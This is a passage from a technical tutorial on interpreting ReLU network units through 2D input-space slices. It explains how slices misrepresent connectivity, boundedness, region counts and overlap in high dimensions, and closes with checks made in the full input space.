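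Paiton and colleagues shade the invalid areas in their CIFAR-10 slices. The problem was more severe on MNIST, where about 90% of the sampled directions in six-dimensional subspaces met the ordinary network's class boundary outside the valid range.

Clipping the pixels back into range is a poor alternative because it bends the plane. The formula (WE)a + (Wp + b) no longer holds, and even a first-layer unit's straight boundary can look bent. Paiton and colleagues tested two earlier pixel-clipping methods on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions meant to be perpendicular remained so after clipping.

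A correctly drawn slice may still be unrepresentative, so it is best to show several. For a single unit, a reasonable set is one plane through data points and three or four that share the unit's gradient as one axis but differ in the other. Each panel should give ‖Pn‖ and the true distance from p, calculated with the local gradient for later units. It also helps to shift the plane without turning it. In the three-input example, moving the slice from x₃ = 0 to x₃ = 2 moves the boundary from x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 to x₁ + 2x₂ = −1 and switches the unit from off to on at the centre of the picture.

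## What a slice hides about a region's shape

Even a slice with correct distances can make a connected response region look disconnected, or an unbounded one look bounded, because the region may continue outside the slice. If a path within the shaded area joins two inputs, however, they are also connected within the region in the full input space, because the slice is part of that space. Likewise, a shaded area that extends forever belongs to an unbounded region.

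| On the slice | In the full input space |
|---|---|
| A path links two points inside the region | The same path links them |
| The region has separate areas | It isn't convex, but it may be in one piece |
| The region runs on forever | It is unbounded |
| The region has a closed outline | It may still be unbounded |
| The region has a dent | It isn't convex |
| The region has no dents | It may have dents elsewhere |
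| The region surrounds a hole | A loop around the hole may be able to slip off it |

### Separate areas that join off the plane

Consider a ReLU network with inputs x, y and w and a second-layer unit whose activation is ReLU(|x| + 2|w| − 1). Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the unit can compute this from four first-layer units, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(w) and ReLU(−w), with weights 1, 1, 2 and 2 and a bias of −1.

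On the slice w = 0, the unit is on where |x| is above 1. This gives two half-planes separated by a strip of width 2 where the unit is off, and any path between them on the slice must cross that strip. But a path that leaves the slice and passes through (0, 0, 0.6) connects (−2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) without the unit switching off. The pre-activation falls steadily from 1 to 0.2 at (0, 0, 0.6), then rises back to 1.

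Shifting the slice shows the connection. At w = 0.25 the strip is 1 wide, at w = 0.5 it shrinks to a line, and beyond that the unit is on everywhere. The silent region is a prism that runs along the y-axis and has a diamond-shaped cross-section, and the response region surrounds it.

Holes in a slice can also be misleading. On the slice y = 0, the response region surrounds a silent diamond. A loop around this diamond can't shrink to a point within the response region, even in the full space, because the silent region is an endless prism. Adding |y| to the pre-activation leaves the slice unchanged but turns the prism into a bounded solid, so the loop can slip over its end and shrink to a point.

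In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found such detours in image classifiers, although they studied the regions of classes (all the inputs that a network assigns to one class), not those of hidden units. They searched for paths between pairs of inputs in the same class region. Their algorithm tries the straight line first. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves its midpoint to the nearest point of the class and repeats the process on both halves. In one example, the straight line between two images crosses the regions of four other classes on a slice, but a path with a few bends stays inside the right one. The algorithm found a path for every pair tested, 1,000 in each of three groups. Some pairs consisted of two ordinary images, while others included an image from another class, or random noise, altered to change its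 predicted class.

The detours can be small. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) took two images that a classifier confidently labelled as jackfruit and found the point on the line between them where the classifier did worst. They then moved this point, only at right angles to the line, to improve the classifier's performance there. The largest change to any pixel was 1–5% of the image's largest pixel value, and the loss stayed low along the whole path through the new point. Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that even in networks with random weights, any two inputs with the same prediction are connected. Their proof sketch uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly open cells link up into one large cluster.

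The newest evidence concerns holes and comes from *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026). They joined four images with the same predicted class into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface that stayed inside the class region. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers, at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. They also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It detected the hole when the radius was at least as large as the resolution, but missed it when the radius was half the resolution or less. A denser check of two surfaces from the classifiers found 6 of 8,450 points outside the class. Small holes are therefore still possible. The regions could also have separate parts far from any of the images tested.

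Hidden units may not behave like classes. For example, the unit above has a hole that no surface can fill. The path search still works for hidden units if the test is z > 0 instead of the predicted class. This check can be exact, because z is piecewise linear along each straight segment. Finding a path proves that two areas are connected, but the search may miss a path that exists. It may also need a small random push to start, because standard software sets the gradient of a ReLU to zero at its boundary, and all four first-layer units in the example are exactly at their boundaries at the midpoint (0, 0, 0).

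### Closed outlines around endless regions

Suppose we give the example network a third input that no unit uses. The hexagon where v responds becomes an endless prism, because changing the third input never switches v off. Every slice at a fixed value of the third input still shows the same closed hexagon.

Tilting the slice shows that the prism is endless only if the plane is parallel to the prism's long axis, and a randomly oriented plane has zero probability of that. The same problem occurs in a network with 784 inputs that computes x and y as two different weighted sums of the inputs and passes them to the example network. The response region of v is then endless in 782 independent directions, but a randomly oriented slice still shows a closed hexagon, usually a stretched one. Taking more random slices would make the wrong conclusion, that the region is bounded, look better supported.

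The network's architecture is often more informative than the picture. Suppose a second-layer unit reads m first-layer units, where m is no larger than the number of inputs d. Its pre-activation is

z = a₁h₁ + … + a_m h_m + c, with hᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

If the unit is on at some input x₀, it is also on along an endless ray that starts at x₀.

To prove this, suppose first that some direction v is perpendicular to all the weight vectors wᵢ. Moving any distance along v changes none of the first-layer pre-activations, so z stays the same. Such a direction always exists when m is less than d, because the m equations wᵢ · v = 0 in d unknowns then have a nonzero solution.

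If no such direction exists, m equals d and the weight matrix is invertible, so we can choose any values for the first-layer pre-activations and find an input that produces them. Changing the pre-activation of one first-layer unit, h₁, while keeping the others fixed moves the input along a straight line. We raise this pre-activation without limit if a₁ is positive or zero, and lower it without limit if a₁ is negative. In both cases a₁h₁ never decreases, so z never falls and the unit stays on.

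Since x₀ can be any point in the response region, every separate piece of the region is unbounded. A network with 784 inputs therefore needs more than 784 first-layer units to enclose a region.

With d inputs, a layer of d + 1 units is enough to give a unit in the next layer a bounded response region. For example, if the first layer consists of the d units ReLU(xᵢ) and the unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − … − x_d), then the unit v = ReLU(2 − their sum) has a bounded response region, which is a hexagon when d = 2. Keup and Helias (2022) likewise note in *Origami in N dimensions* that one layer of N + 1 units can approximately separate an N-dimensional ball from its surroundings. But Grigsby and Lindsey proved that a single hidden layer of d + 1 units can't produce more than one bounded piece, except possibly at special thresholds.

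Almost every two-input network that people plot has at least three first-layer units, so closed outlines are common and often belong to regions that really are bounded. Many image networks, however, have fewer first-layer units than inputs. In the MNIST network with three layers of 64 units, whose slice the previous section described, at least 720 independent directions change no first-layer pre-activation. Nothing later in the network changes along these directions either, so every unit that responds at all, at any depth, has an unbounded response region. This argument doesn't cover every image classifier, because a convolutional first layer usually has more units than inputs, and skip connections can carry the input past the first layer.

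### Deep networks no wider than their input

If the first layer has exactly as many units as there are inputs, the widths of the later layers matter too. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every class region is unbounded. The result covers ReLU and any continuous, strictly monotonic activation function. It applies to a hidden unit if we treat the unit's pre-activation as the output and compare it with zero.

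For a ReLU network with invertible weight matrices, a version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Start at an input where the chosen unit is on. If every unit in the earlier layers is also on, move in a direction that doesn't lower z. Either this continues forever or some earlier unit turns off.
2. Find the first layer that contains a unit that is off, and lower that unit's pre-activation further while keeping the rest of its layer fixed. Its activation stays at zero, so nothing later in the network changes.
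3. All the layers before it are fully on, so this moves the input along a straight line. If the line continues forever, the region is unbounded.
4. If a unit in one of those layers turns off along the way, repeat step 2 with that unit. Each repeat starts in an earlier layer, so the process must end with an endless line.

Beise and colleagues also tested the limit by training networks to separate a sphere from a larger one around it, which requires a bounded region. They used 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs and 1, 2 or 10 layers, and trained each combination 100 times. No network whose layers were only as wide as the input reached 100% test accuracy. Some networks with one more unit per layer did, but with 8 and 20 inputs several of these wider designs failed in all 100 attempts, so training may not find a bounded region even when the network is wide enough to form one.

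On MNIST, networks much narrower than 784 units still classified every training image correctly, so telling these digits apart apparently doesn't require bounded class regions. An unbounded class region can also be disconnected. Beise and colleagues construct a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each, in which the region for one class has two separate pieces.

In practice, pixel values are limited, so the valid images fill a box that cuts off every region. The theorem then implies only that every piece of a region inside the box reaches its surface. This is almost uninformative for MNIST, because an image with even one completely black pixel is already on the surface. Knowing that a region is unbounded is therefore a reason to distrust a closed outline on a slice, but it doesn't mean that the unit responds to a wide range of real images.

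### How folding creates separate areas

Some response areas really are separate in the full space, and depth makes it easy to produce many of them. Take two inputs and let p = |x| and q = |y|, which requires four first-layer units. With four second-layer units, a third-layer unit can compute

ReLU(0.5 − |p − 1| − |q − 1|).

This unit responds on one diamond in the (p, q) plane, centred at (1, 1), and on four diamonds in the (x, y) plane, centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1).

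Montúfar and colleagues describe this as folding. Replacing (x, y) with (|x|, |y|) is like folding a sheet of paper along both axes, so that the four quadrants lie on top of one another. Any pattern the later layers compute on the folded sheet appears in all four quadrants when the sheet is unfolded.

A layer can fold each axis more than once. The sum ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2) + ReLU(2x − 4) rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and rises to 1 again at x = 3, so it folds the intervals [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3] onto [0, 1]. This formula is from the paper's appendix. The main text has 2x − 1 and 2x − 2 instead of 2x − 2 and 2x − 4, which puts the folds half a unit apart.

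With p units for each of d inputs, one layer can fold p^d hypercubes onto one, and the numbers for successive layers multiply. For two inputs, two layers of six units (three per input) can fold 9 × 9 = 81 squares onto one. A later unit that responds on a single patch of the folded square then has 81 separate response areas.

With hundreds of inputs, a slice can show only a tiny fraction of these copies. Taking the absolute value of each of 784 inputs requires 1,568 units and folds 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces of the input space together, but a plane along two of the input axes crosses at most four of them. The copies may also be hard to recognise. Folds don't have to follow the axes or preserve lengths, so one copy can be larger than another or point in a different direction.

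These constructions use chosen weights, and training may not produce anything so regular. Montúfar and colleagues looked for folding in a network with three hidden layers trained on photographs of faces. They picked a third-layer unit, found three training images that gave it an activation near 2.5, and adjusted each along the unit's local gradient until the activation was exactly 2.5. The three resulting inputs were clearly different faces, all in the same level set, and they interpreted the unit as responding to a wide-open mouth and open eyes. Nobody searched for a path between the three inputs, so they may all lie in one connected response area.

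Keup and Helias looked for folding without relying on a picture of the data. They trained a network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units to classify poker hands. Even a three-dimensional plot of the data was of little use, so they plotted the distribution of each unit's pre-activation for each class. If a unit's fold helps separate one class from another that surrounds it, the surrounding class should have few values near zero and more on one or both sides. Many units developed such gaps during training, and silencing 10 of the units with larger gaps reduced accuracy more than silencing 10 with smaller ones. These distributions are as easy to plot for 784 inputs as for 10, but they don't show how many separate areas a unit has.

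### Most neighbouring regions are off the plane

A slice also hides most of a linear region's neighbours. Two linear regions are neighbours if they share a face, meaning that exactly one unit switches between them. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all fully connected ReLU networks with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. This limit is 4 in the plane and 1,568 with 784 inputs.

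The proof adds units one at a time and counts faces. Each face belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. It is therefore enough to show that the number of faces never exceeds d times the number of regions.

Suppose the boundary of a new unit has f flat pieces, which meet the existing faces in g places. The new unit adds f regions. It also adds f + g faces, because each of the f pieces is a new face and each existing face that the boundary cuts in two adds one more. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, and the f pieces are its regions, so we can assume that the theorem already holds there and g is at most (d − 1)f. The new unit therefore adds at most df faces, and the ratio of faces to regions stays at or below d.

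In the example network, the three first-layer lines make 7 regions and 9 faces, an average of 2.57 neighbours per region. The hexagon has 6 sides and 6 corners, so it adds 6 regions and 12 faces and raises the average to 3.23.

Gaines and Bi then measured complete networks trained to separate three clusters of points. The table gives averages over five networks.

| Inputs | Limit on average neighbours | Neighbours, one layer of 4 | Neighbours, four layers of 16 | Crossings between the most distant regions, four layers of 16 | Bounded regions, one layer of 16 |
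|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.91 | 3.94 | 81 | 77% |
| 3 | 6 | 3.73 | 5.91 | 82 | 65% |
| 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 7.85 | 76 | 54% |
| 5 | 10 | 4.00 | 9.80 | 71 | 44% |

The larger networks come close to the limit. With the number of units fixed, the share of bounded linear regions falls as inputs are added. For a single layer with d inputs, this follows from the standard result that m hyperplanes in general position leave C(m − 1, d) bounded pieces, where C(m − 1, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from m − 1. This count is zero when m is no larger than d.

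The number of boundaries that must be crossed to get between the most distant linear regions hardly depends on the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi proved an upper bound of order m^ℓ for ℓ layers of m units, also independent of the number of inputs, and the measured values are far lower. A fairly short chain of neighbouring regions therefore links any two linear regions in these networks, though the chain may pass through regions where a particular unit is off.

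Each unit contributes at most one face to a region, so in networks with many inputs, the number of units can limit the number of neighbours more tightly than 2d. In the MNIST network with three layers of 64 units, no region can have more than 192 neighbours. Gaines and Bi also proved that every region has at least as many neighbours as the smaller of d and the number of first-layer units, which is 64 for this network. On a slice of the same network, regions have at most 4 neighbours on average.

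If a unit is on in some linear region, it is also on in every neighbouring region except the one across the unit's own boundary, if there is one. In the MNIST network, each linear region where the unit is on therefore has at least 63 neighbours where it is also on, and the slice shows only a few of them. The other neighbours make it more plausible that a path outside the slice goes around a gap seen in it.

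Gaines and Bi also found that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours than other regions, often more than 2d. They tested a network that predicts house prices from 8 inputs and the final layers of two image classifiers. Those layers received 5 numbers for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10 from earlier layers, rather than an image's full set of pixels. In the MNIST network, the regions around the data gained neighbours during training.

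Size might explain part of the difference. A data point is more likely to land in a large region than in a small one, and large regions tend to have more faces. For randomly placed lines in the plane, the region around a chosen point has about 4.9 sides on average, compared with 4 for all regions. The searches of the house-price and CIFAR-10 networks also stopped early, so the comparison group came from near each search's starting point. Counting the neighbours of regions that contain random points from the same part of the space would help separate the effect of the data from that of size.

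## How the size and overlap of regions change with dimension

A slice that shows distances correctly can still mislead about how often a unit responds and how much two units' regions overlap, because volumes and angles behave differently in high dimensions. The calculations below compare 2 input dimensions with 784. They first assume that inputs fill the space evenly, which real data do not.

### Size

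Suppose the inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and a first-layer unit's boundary passes 0.1 from the centre, with the centre on the inactive side. In two dimensions, the unit's response region covers (arccos 0.1 − 0.1√0.99)/π of the disc, or 43.6%. In 784 dimensions, it covers 0.25% of the ball.

The squared length of a random point in the ball averages d/(d + 2). Each of the d coordinates contributes equally to this average, so the point's position along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 2). As d grows, positions along that direction concentrate near the centre, and fewer points lie beyond a boundary at 0.1.

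| Inputs | Standard deviation along the weight vector | Share of the ball where the unit is on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 43.6% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 37.3% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 15.7% |
| 784 | 0.036 | 0.25% |

*Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) uses a simple upper bound on the share of a unit ball that lies beyond a flat boundary at distance r from the centre. That part fits inside half a ball of radius √(1 − r²), so in d dimensions its share is at most ½(1 − r²)^(d/2). For r = 0.1 and 784 inputs, the bound is 1%, about four times the true value.

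A slice through the centre that contains the weight vector shows the boundary at its true distance. The response region fills 43.6% of the disc in this slice, but only one input in 400 switches the unit on. Flipping the signs of the weights and bias gives a unit that is on for 99.75% of inputs. A unit with 784 inputs responds to 43.6% of the ball only if its boundary is within 0.006 of the centre. The shaded area is therefore a poor guide to how often a unit responds, and each panel should also give the share of the dataset that switches the unit on.

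### Overlap

Consider two first-layer units with zero biases, and inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Only an input's component in the plane of the two weight vectors affects the units, and this component is equally likely to point in any direction. Each unit is on for half of the directions. If the angle between the weight vectors is θ, the two halves share a wedge of angle π − θ, so the probability that both units are on is

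(π − θ)/(2π) = 1/4 + arcsin(cos θ)/(2π).

The squared cosine of the angle between two random weight vectors averages 1/d, by the same argument as for random slices earlier, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size.

| | 2 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine | 0.71 or −0.71 | 0.036 or −0.036 |
| Angle | 45° or 135° | 88° or 92° |
| Both units on | 37.5% or 12.5% | 25.6% or 24.4% |
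| Second on when the first is on | 75% or 25% | 51% or 49% |

With 784 input dimensions, knowing that one unit is on barely helps predict whether another is on, and 99% of pairs overlap on between 23.5% and 26.5% of inputs. With two input dimensions, every overlap from 0 to 50% is equally likely. A random two-dimensional slice through the centre of the 784-dimensional space can also show any overlap in that range, even though the overlap in the full space is close to 25%.

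In a layer of 64 units with two inputs, at least two weight vectors must point within 5.6 degrees of each other. With 784 inputs, Gorban and Tyukin's bounds imply that all 2,016 pairs of 64 random vectors have cosines between −0.2 and 0.2 with more than 99.9% probability. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, call such vectors quasiorthogonal and note that their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. Two nearly identical boundaries in a two-input plot may therefore be a coincidence, but two nearly parallel weight vectors in a network with 784 inputs almost certainly come from training or from a deliberate choice of starting weights.

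### Patterns

Let R(m, d) be the number of activation patterns that m first-layer units produce with d inputs, when their boundaries are in general position (a small shift of any boundary leaves the count unchanged). The first m − 1 boundaries divide the space into R(m − 1, d) regions. They also divide the last boundary, which has d − 1 dimensions, into R(m − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. So

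R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1).

Binomial coefficients obey the same rule, C(m, k) = C(m − 1, k) + C(m − 1, k − 1). Starting from a single region when there are no units, this gives

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky (1975). For eight units it gives:

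| Inputs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 37 | 93 | 163 | 219 | 247 | 255 | 256 |

With 64 units, a plane has 2,081 regions, each with its own pattern of active and inactive units, while a 784-dimensional space has all 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. MNIST's 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000 of these, so nearly all the regions contain no training data. If two units never respond together in a two-input plot, the only reason may be that the plane has too little room for every pattern.

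For a fixed number of hidden units, adding a layer can raise the maximum number of regions when there are few inputs and lower it when there are many. With 22 hidden units and two inputs, one layer can make at most 254 regions, while the maximum for two layers of 11 is at least 1,675, a lower bound that Serra and colleagues quote from Montúfar and colleagues. With 784 inputs, one layer can make all 2²² = 4,194,304 possible regions. Two layers of 11 can't, because where only k first-layer units are on, at most k of the second layer's inputs vary. The second layer can cut such a region into at most C(11, 0) + … + C(11, k) pieces. Adding this up over all 2,048 first-layer patterns gives at most 2,449,868 regions.

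Serra and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, a single layer can produce more regions than the same units divided equally among several layers. When they exactly counted the regions in small networks trained on MNIST, the number changed with the layer widths much as their upper bound did.

### Selectivity

A first-layer unit with d inputs has d + 1 adjustable parameters, d weights and one bias. If d + 1 points don't all lie on one hyperplane, the equations w·xᵢ + b = tᵢ have a solution for every choice of the values tᵢ. Setting tᵢ to 1 for any subset of the points and to −1 for the rest gives a unit whose active half-space contains that subset and none of the other points. This works for 3 such points in the plane and for 785 with 784 inputs.

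With more points, some subsets become impossible. Each point divides the possible weights and biases into those that switch the unit on for it and those that don't, so counting subsets is another count of regions. For n points in general position, a half-space can pick out

2 [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)]

of the 2ⁿ subsets. This is a version of a theorem that Cover published in 1965. For the four corners of a square it gives 14 of 16, and the two missing subsets are the diagonal pairs from the XOR problem. Exactly half of the subsets are possible when n is 2(d + 1), which is 6 points in the plane and 1,570 with 784 inputs.

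Given 500 images in general position with 784 pixels each, for any group of them there is a half-space that contains that group and none of the other images. So the fact that a single unit could separate a group is no evidence that the group is meaningful. Testing the unit on new images is more informative.

Gorban and Tyukin proved that single points are even easier to pick out if they are random. If 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly at random from a ball in 100 dimensions, then with more than 99% probability, a hyperplane can separate each point from all the others. The proof uses the size calculation above. Nearly every point lies close to the surface of the ball, and other points rarely extend as far in its direction, so a hyperplane perpendicular to the point's vector can separate it from the rest. A unit could do this with the point as its weight vector and a suitable bias.

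The same bound allows about 8 × 10⁵⁷ points with 784 inputs. It gives no guarantee in two dimensions, where separation often does fail. If 1,000 random points lie in a disc, a line can separate only about 34 of them individually from all the others. These are the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

These theorems make strong assumptions. Gorban and Tyukin require points to be drawn independently, either uniformly from a ball or from a cube with independent coordinates that each have some minimum variance. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent. Grechuk and colleagues allow dependent points and much less uniform distributions, provided that extreme values are rare and no tiny volume holds much of the probability. In one of their examples with 100 dimensions, the density can be up to 3.1 × 10¹² times that of a uniform distribution. With 99% probability,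 a random point is then separable from any given set of 828,180 points in the ball. But their guarantee that every point in a set is separable from the others covers only about 910 points.

### Data with fewer dimensions than the input

Real images fill very little of their input space. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu et al., 2021) used the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours to estimate how many variables are needed to describe common datasets. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on the number of neighbours used. Each ImageNet image has 150,528 inputs. On artificial images with ten adjustable variables, the method gave an estimate of about ten.

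*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that shrinking MNIST images can lower their estimated intrinsic dimension.

The objection is therefore that 784 is the wrong dimension to use in the formulas. The last column below shows the results if the data fill a flat 13-dimensional ball inside the 784-dimensional space. The overlap results instead assume that the inputs are normally distributed within those 13 dimensions.

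| Calculation | 2 inputs | 784 inputs, data fill the space | 784 inputs, data on a 13-dimensional flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit on, boundary at 0.1 | 43.6% | 0.25% | 36% if the weight vector lies in the flat, about 0.15% on average if it is random |
| Both units on, typical positive cosine | 37.5% | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| Patterns of 8 units | 37 | 256 | 256 |
| Patterns of 64 units | 2,081 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
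| Points with every subset separable | 3 | 785 | 14 |

The result for size depends on the weight vector. A random weight vector points almost entirely out of the flat that contains the data, so the data vary little along it. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (Zhang, 2026) proves a general version for data with independent coordinates. If the total variance stays bounded, the spread along a random direction shrinks towards zero as input dimensions are added, however few dimensions the data occupy.

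Training can change this, because each update to a first-layer weight vector in plain gradient descent is a weighted sum of training inputs and so moves the vector only in directions that the data span. A trained unit could therefore fall anywhere between the two figures in the table, and measuring how often it is on is the only reliable way to find out where.

The other rows assume a flat set, but image data are probably curved. A circle is one-dimensional, but a line can cross it twice, and a half-plane can pick out any subset of three points on it. The curve of inputs (t, t², …, t⁷⁸⁴) is a more extreme one-dimensional example. No hyperplane contains 785 of its points, so a half-space can pick out any subset of any 785 points on it. This is the same number as for the full 784-dimensional space, even though only t varies along the curve.

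*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) defines separation capacity as the number of points beyond which most subsets become impossible to separate. For almost all datasets drawn from a given set, this capacity depends on how many dimensions the parts of that set span, not on how many variables describe it. The paper's separating hyperplanes pass through the origin, so a bias adds one dimension.

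The number to compute for selectivity is therefore the rank of the data matrix with a column of ones added. Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be far too low for this purpose. But the rank can overstate how much selectivity is achievable in practice, because separating points along directions in which they barely differ requires very large weights, and a little noise in the images can undo the separation.

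The objection applies most strongly to the stochastic separation theorems. Grechuk and colleagues themselves stress that the dimension of the data is what matters, since points along a straight line are one-dimensional however many coordinates describe them. With 13 dimensions, Gorban and Tyukin's bound for a ball doesn't cover even one point, and with 43 it covers about 140. Real images may still be separable, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

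By Zhang's theorem, two low-dimensional classes with different means and bounded variance become separable with high probability as the number of inputs grows, provided the direction of projection meets a certain condition. Adding inputs is not enough by itself, because along a random direction the gap between two fixed means shrinks at the same rate as the spread.

### How many regions deep networks have

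The pattern formula covers one layer. For deep networks, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the number of layers, as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) summarises. Hanin and Rolnick showed in their June 2019 paper on activation patterns that typical networks have far fewer regions.

Their theorem concerns networks with random weights and biases. Let N be the total number of hidden units. In any sufficiently large cube of inputs, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

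(TN)^d / d! if N is at least d, and 2^N otherwise,

where T depends on the size of the gradients and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect T. For the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick expect about N^d/d! regions, which is also roughly the count for a single layer of N units when N is much larger than d. With two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this is 96²/2 = 4,608. Specially chosen weights could produce at least 34 million regions in the same network.

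A proposed explanation for the gap is that a deep network has more regions than a single-layer network only if its units typically switch on and off many times as the input moves across the space. To do this, each unit's pre-activation must either swing over a wide range or make smaller swings around exactly the level where the unit switches. Random weights rarely produce either pattern, and training doesn't seem to find weights that do.

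In networks trained on MNIST, the number of regions on planes through the origin and two training images started near N²/2, fell slightly, then recovered. It never grew exponentially over 20 epochs.

Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task where more regions should help. The network with three layers of 32 units ended with somewhat more than 4,608 regions, except on the largest task, where training failed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights made little difference. Qi and colleagues found a lower starting count of 1,151 for the same layer widths, at least partly because they counted regions only within a square, while Hanin and Rolnick counted them in the whole plane.

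Gaines and Bi's counts for trained networks, given earlier, provide a check in more than two dimensions. Their four layers of 16 units have about as many regions as the formula gives for one layer of 64:

| Inputs | One layer of 64, by formula | Four layers of 16, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | about 2,100 |
| 3 | 43,745 | about 55,000 |
| 4 | 679,121 | about 620,000 |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | about 5 million |

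With hundreds of inputs, the theorem can fail to limit the number of regions. An MNIST network with three layers of 64 units has 192 hidden units and 784 inputs, so the bound is 2¹⁹², which allows every possible activation pattern. The finding that deep networks have surprisingly few regions therefore applies to slices of this network's input space, but the theorem doesn't establish it for the full space.

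Later work has made the result more exact and tested where it holds. For very wide random networks with one input, *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that the average number of regions is about one per hidden unit, and *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* gives each layer's contribution to the count within a chosen interval. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists similar results for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums.

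The architecture allows many more regions than these low counts. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restricted the weights so that a network of depth k starts with 2^k regions and keeps them during training. On convex functions of one input, their networks were several orders of magnitude more accurate than randomly initialised ones. They describe their extension to more inputs as preliminary.

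In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris (2023) extended the theory to data on a curved low-dimensional set. They proved that the density of boundaries within such a set depends on the set's own dimension and shape, and does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In one experiment, they placed a circle in input spaces of increasing dimension and trained networks with 26 hidden units on it. The number of regions around the circle stayed roughly proportional to the number of units.

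Another experiment compared two kinds of path between portraits made by an image generator. One path passed through 100 generated faces, and the other was a straight line through pixel space, where most points are blends of two faces. The path through faces crossed fewer regions per unit of length. The network was trained on random labels, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. If it does, a flat slice through three photographs shows boundaries closer together than they are among realistic images.

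## Testing a reading in the full input space

The checks below run the network on real inputs or take measurements in the full input space, so most of them don't depend on the choice of plane. Each tests a different part of a reading, such as how often a unit responds, whether two inputs belong to the same piece of its region, or how close the region's boundary comes to the data.

### How often the unit is on

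The easiest check is to run images not used in training through the network and count how many switch the unit on. The network should be in evaluation mode, because dropout turns off random units during training. The count belongs in the slice's caption because, as the previous section showed, the shaded area is a poor guide to how often a unit responds.

The standard error of an on-rate p estimated from n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.2 percentage points for a rate of 5% in 10,000 images. If none of the images switches the unit on, the true rate is probably below 0.03%, but it need not be zero. Counting each class separately also helps, since a unit that is on for 10% of all images might respond to one digit or to a tenth of the images of each digit.

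The on-rate treats an activation of 0.01 like an activation of 10, so a second count with a higher threshold is useful. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* describes a count of how many of 100,000 natural image patches gave each model neuron at least half of its maximum activation. Neurons that inhibited one another reached this level for fewer patches than linear neurons with identical input weights, so a picture of a unit's weights can't replace the count. A single unusual patch can set the maximum, so a threshold based on a high percentile of the activations would be steadier.

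Both counts describe one dataset. A unit that is silent on every handwritten digit may respond to photographs of clothing.

### Different inputs with the same activation

A slice can suggest that a unit responds to one kind of image. To test this, one can look for very different images that give the unit exactly the same activation. Montúfar and colleagues did this with the unit's local linear map, the affine function that it computes around a given input. The polygon-splitting loop computes the gradient g of this map for each region, and automatic differentiation gives it at a single input. To reach a target activation c above zero from an input x, the search moves to

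x + (c − z(x)) g / ‖g‖².

If the new input lies in the same linear region, its activation is exactly c. Otherwise the activation may differ from c, in which case the search recomputes g and tries again.

In the example network, v has an activation of 0.1 at the input (1.8, 0.1), and the target is 0.5. The gradient there is (−1, −1), so the first step leads to (1.6, −0.1). This step crosses the boundary of h₂, and the activation of v rises to only 0.4. The gradient is now (−1, 0), and a second step leads to (1.5, −0.1), where the activation is exactly 0.5.

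Montúfar and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 units to recognise facial expressions, with an error of 20.49%. They show three different faces that each drive one third-layer unit to 2.5, so the unit ignores many differences between faces. But any first-layer unit also gives the same response to very different images, because its level set is a flat hyperplane, and with hundreds of inputs that hyperplane contains images that look nothing alike. Finding three different inputs that produce the same activation is therefore not evidence of folding or of separate response areas.

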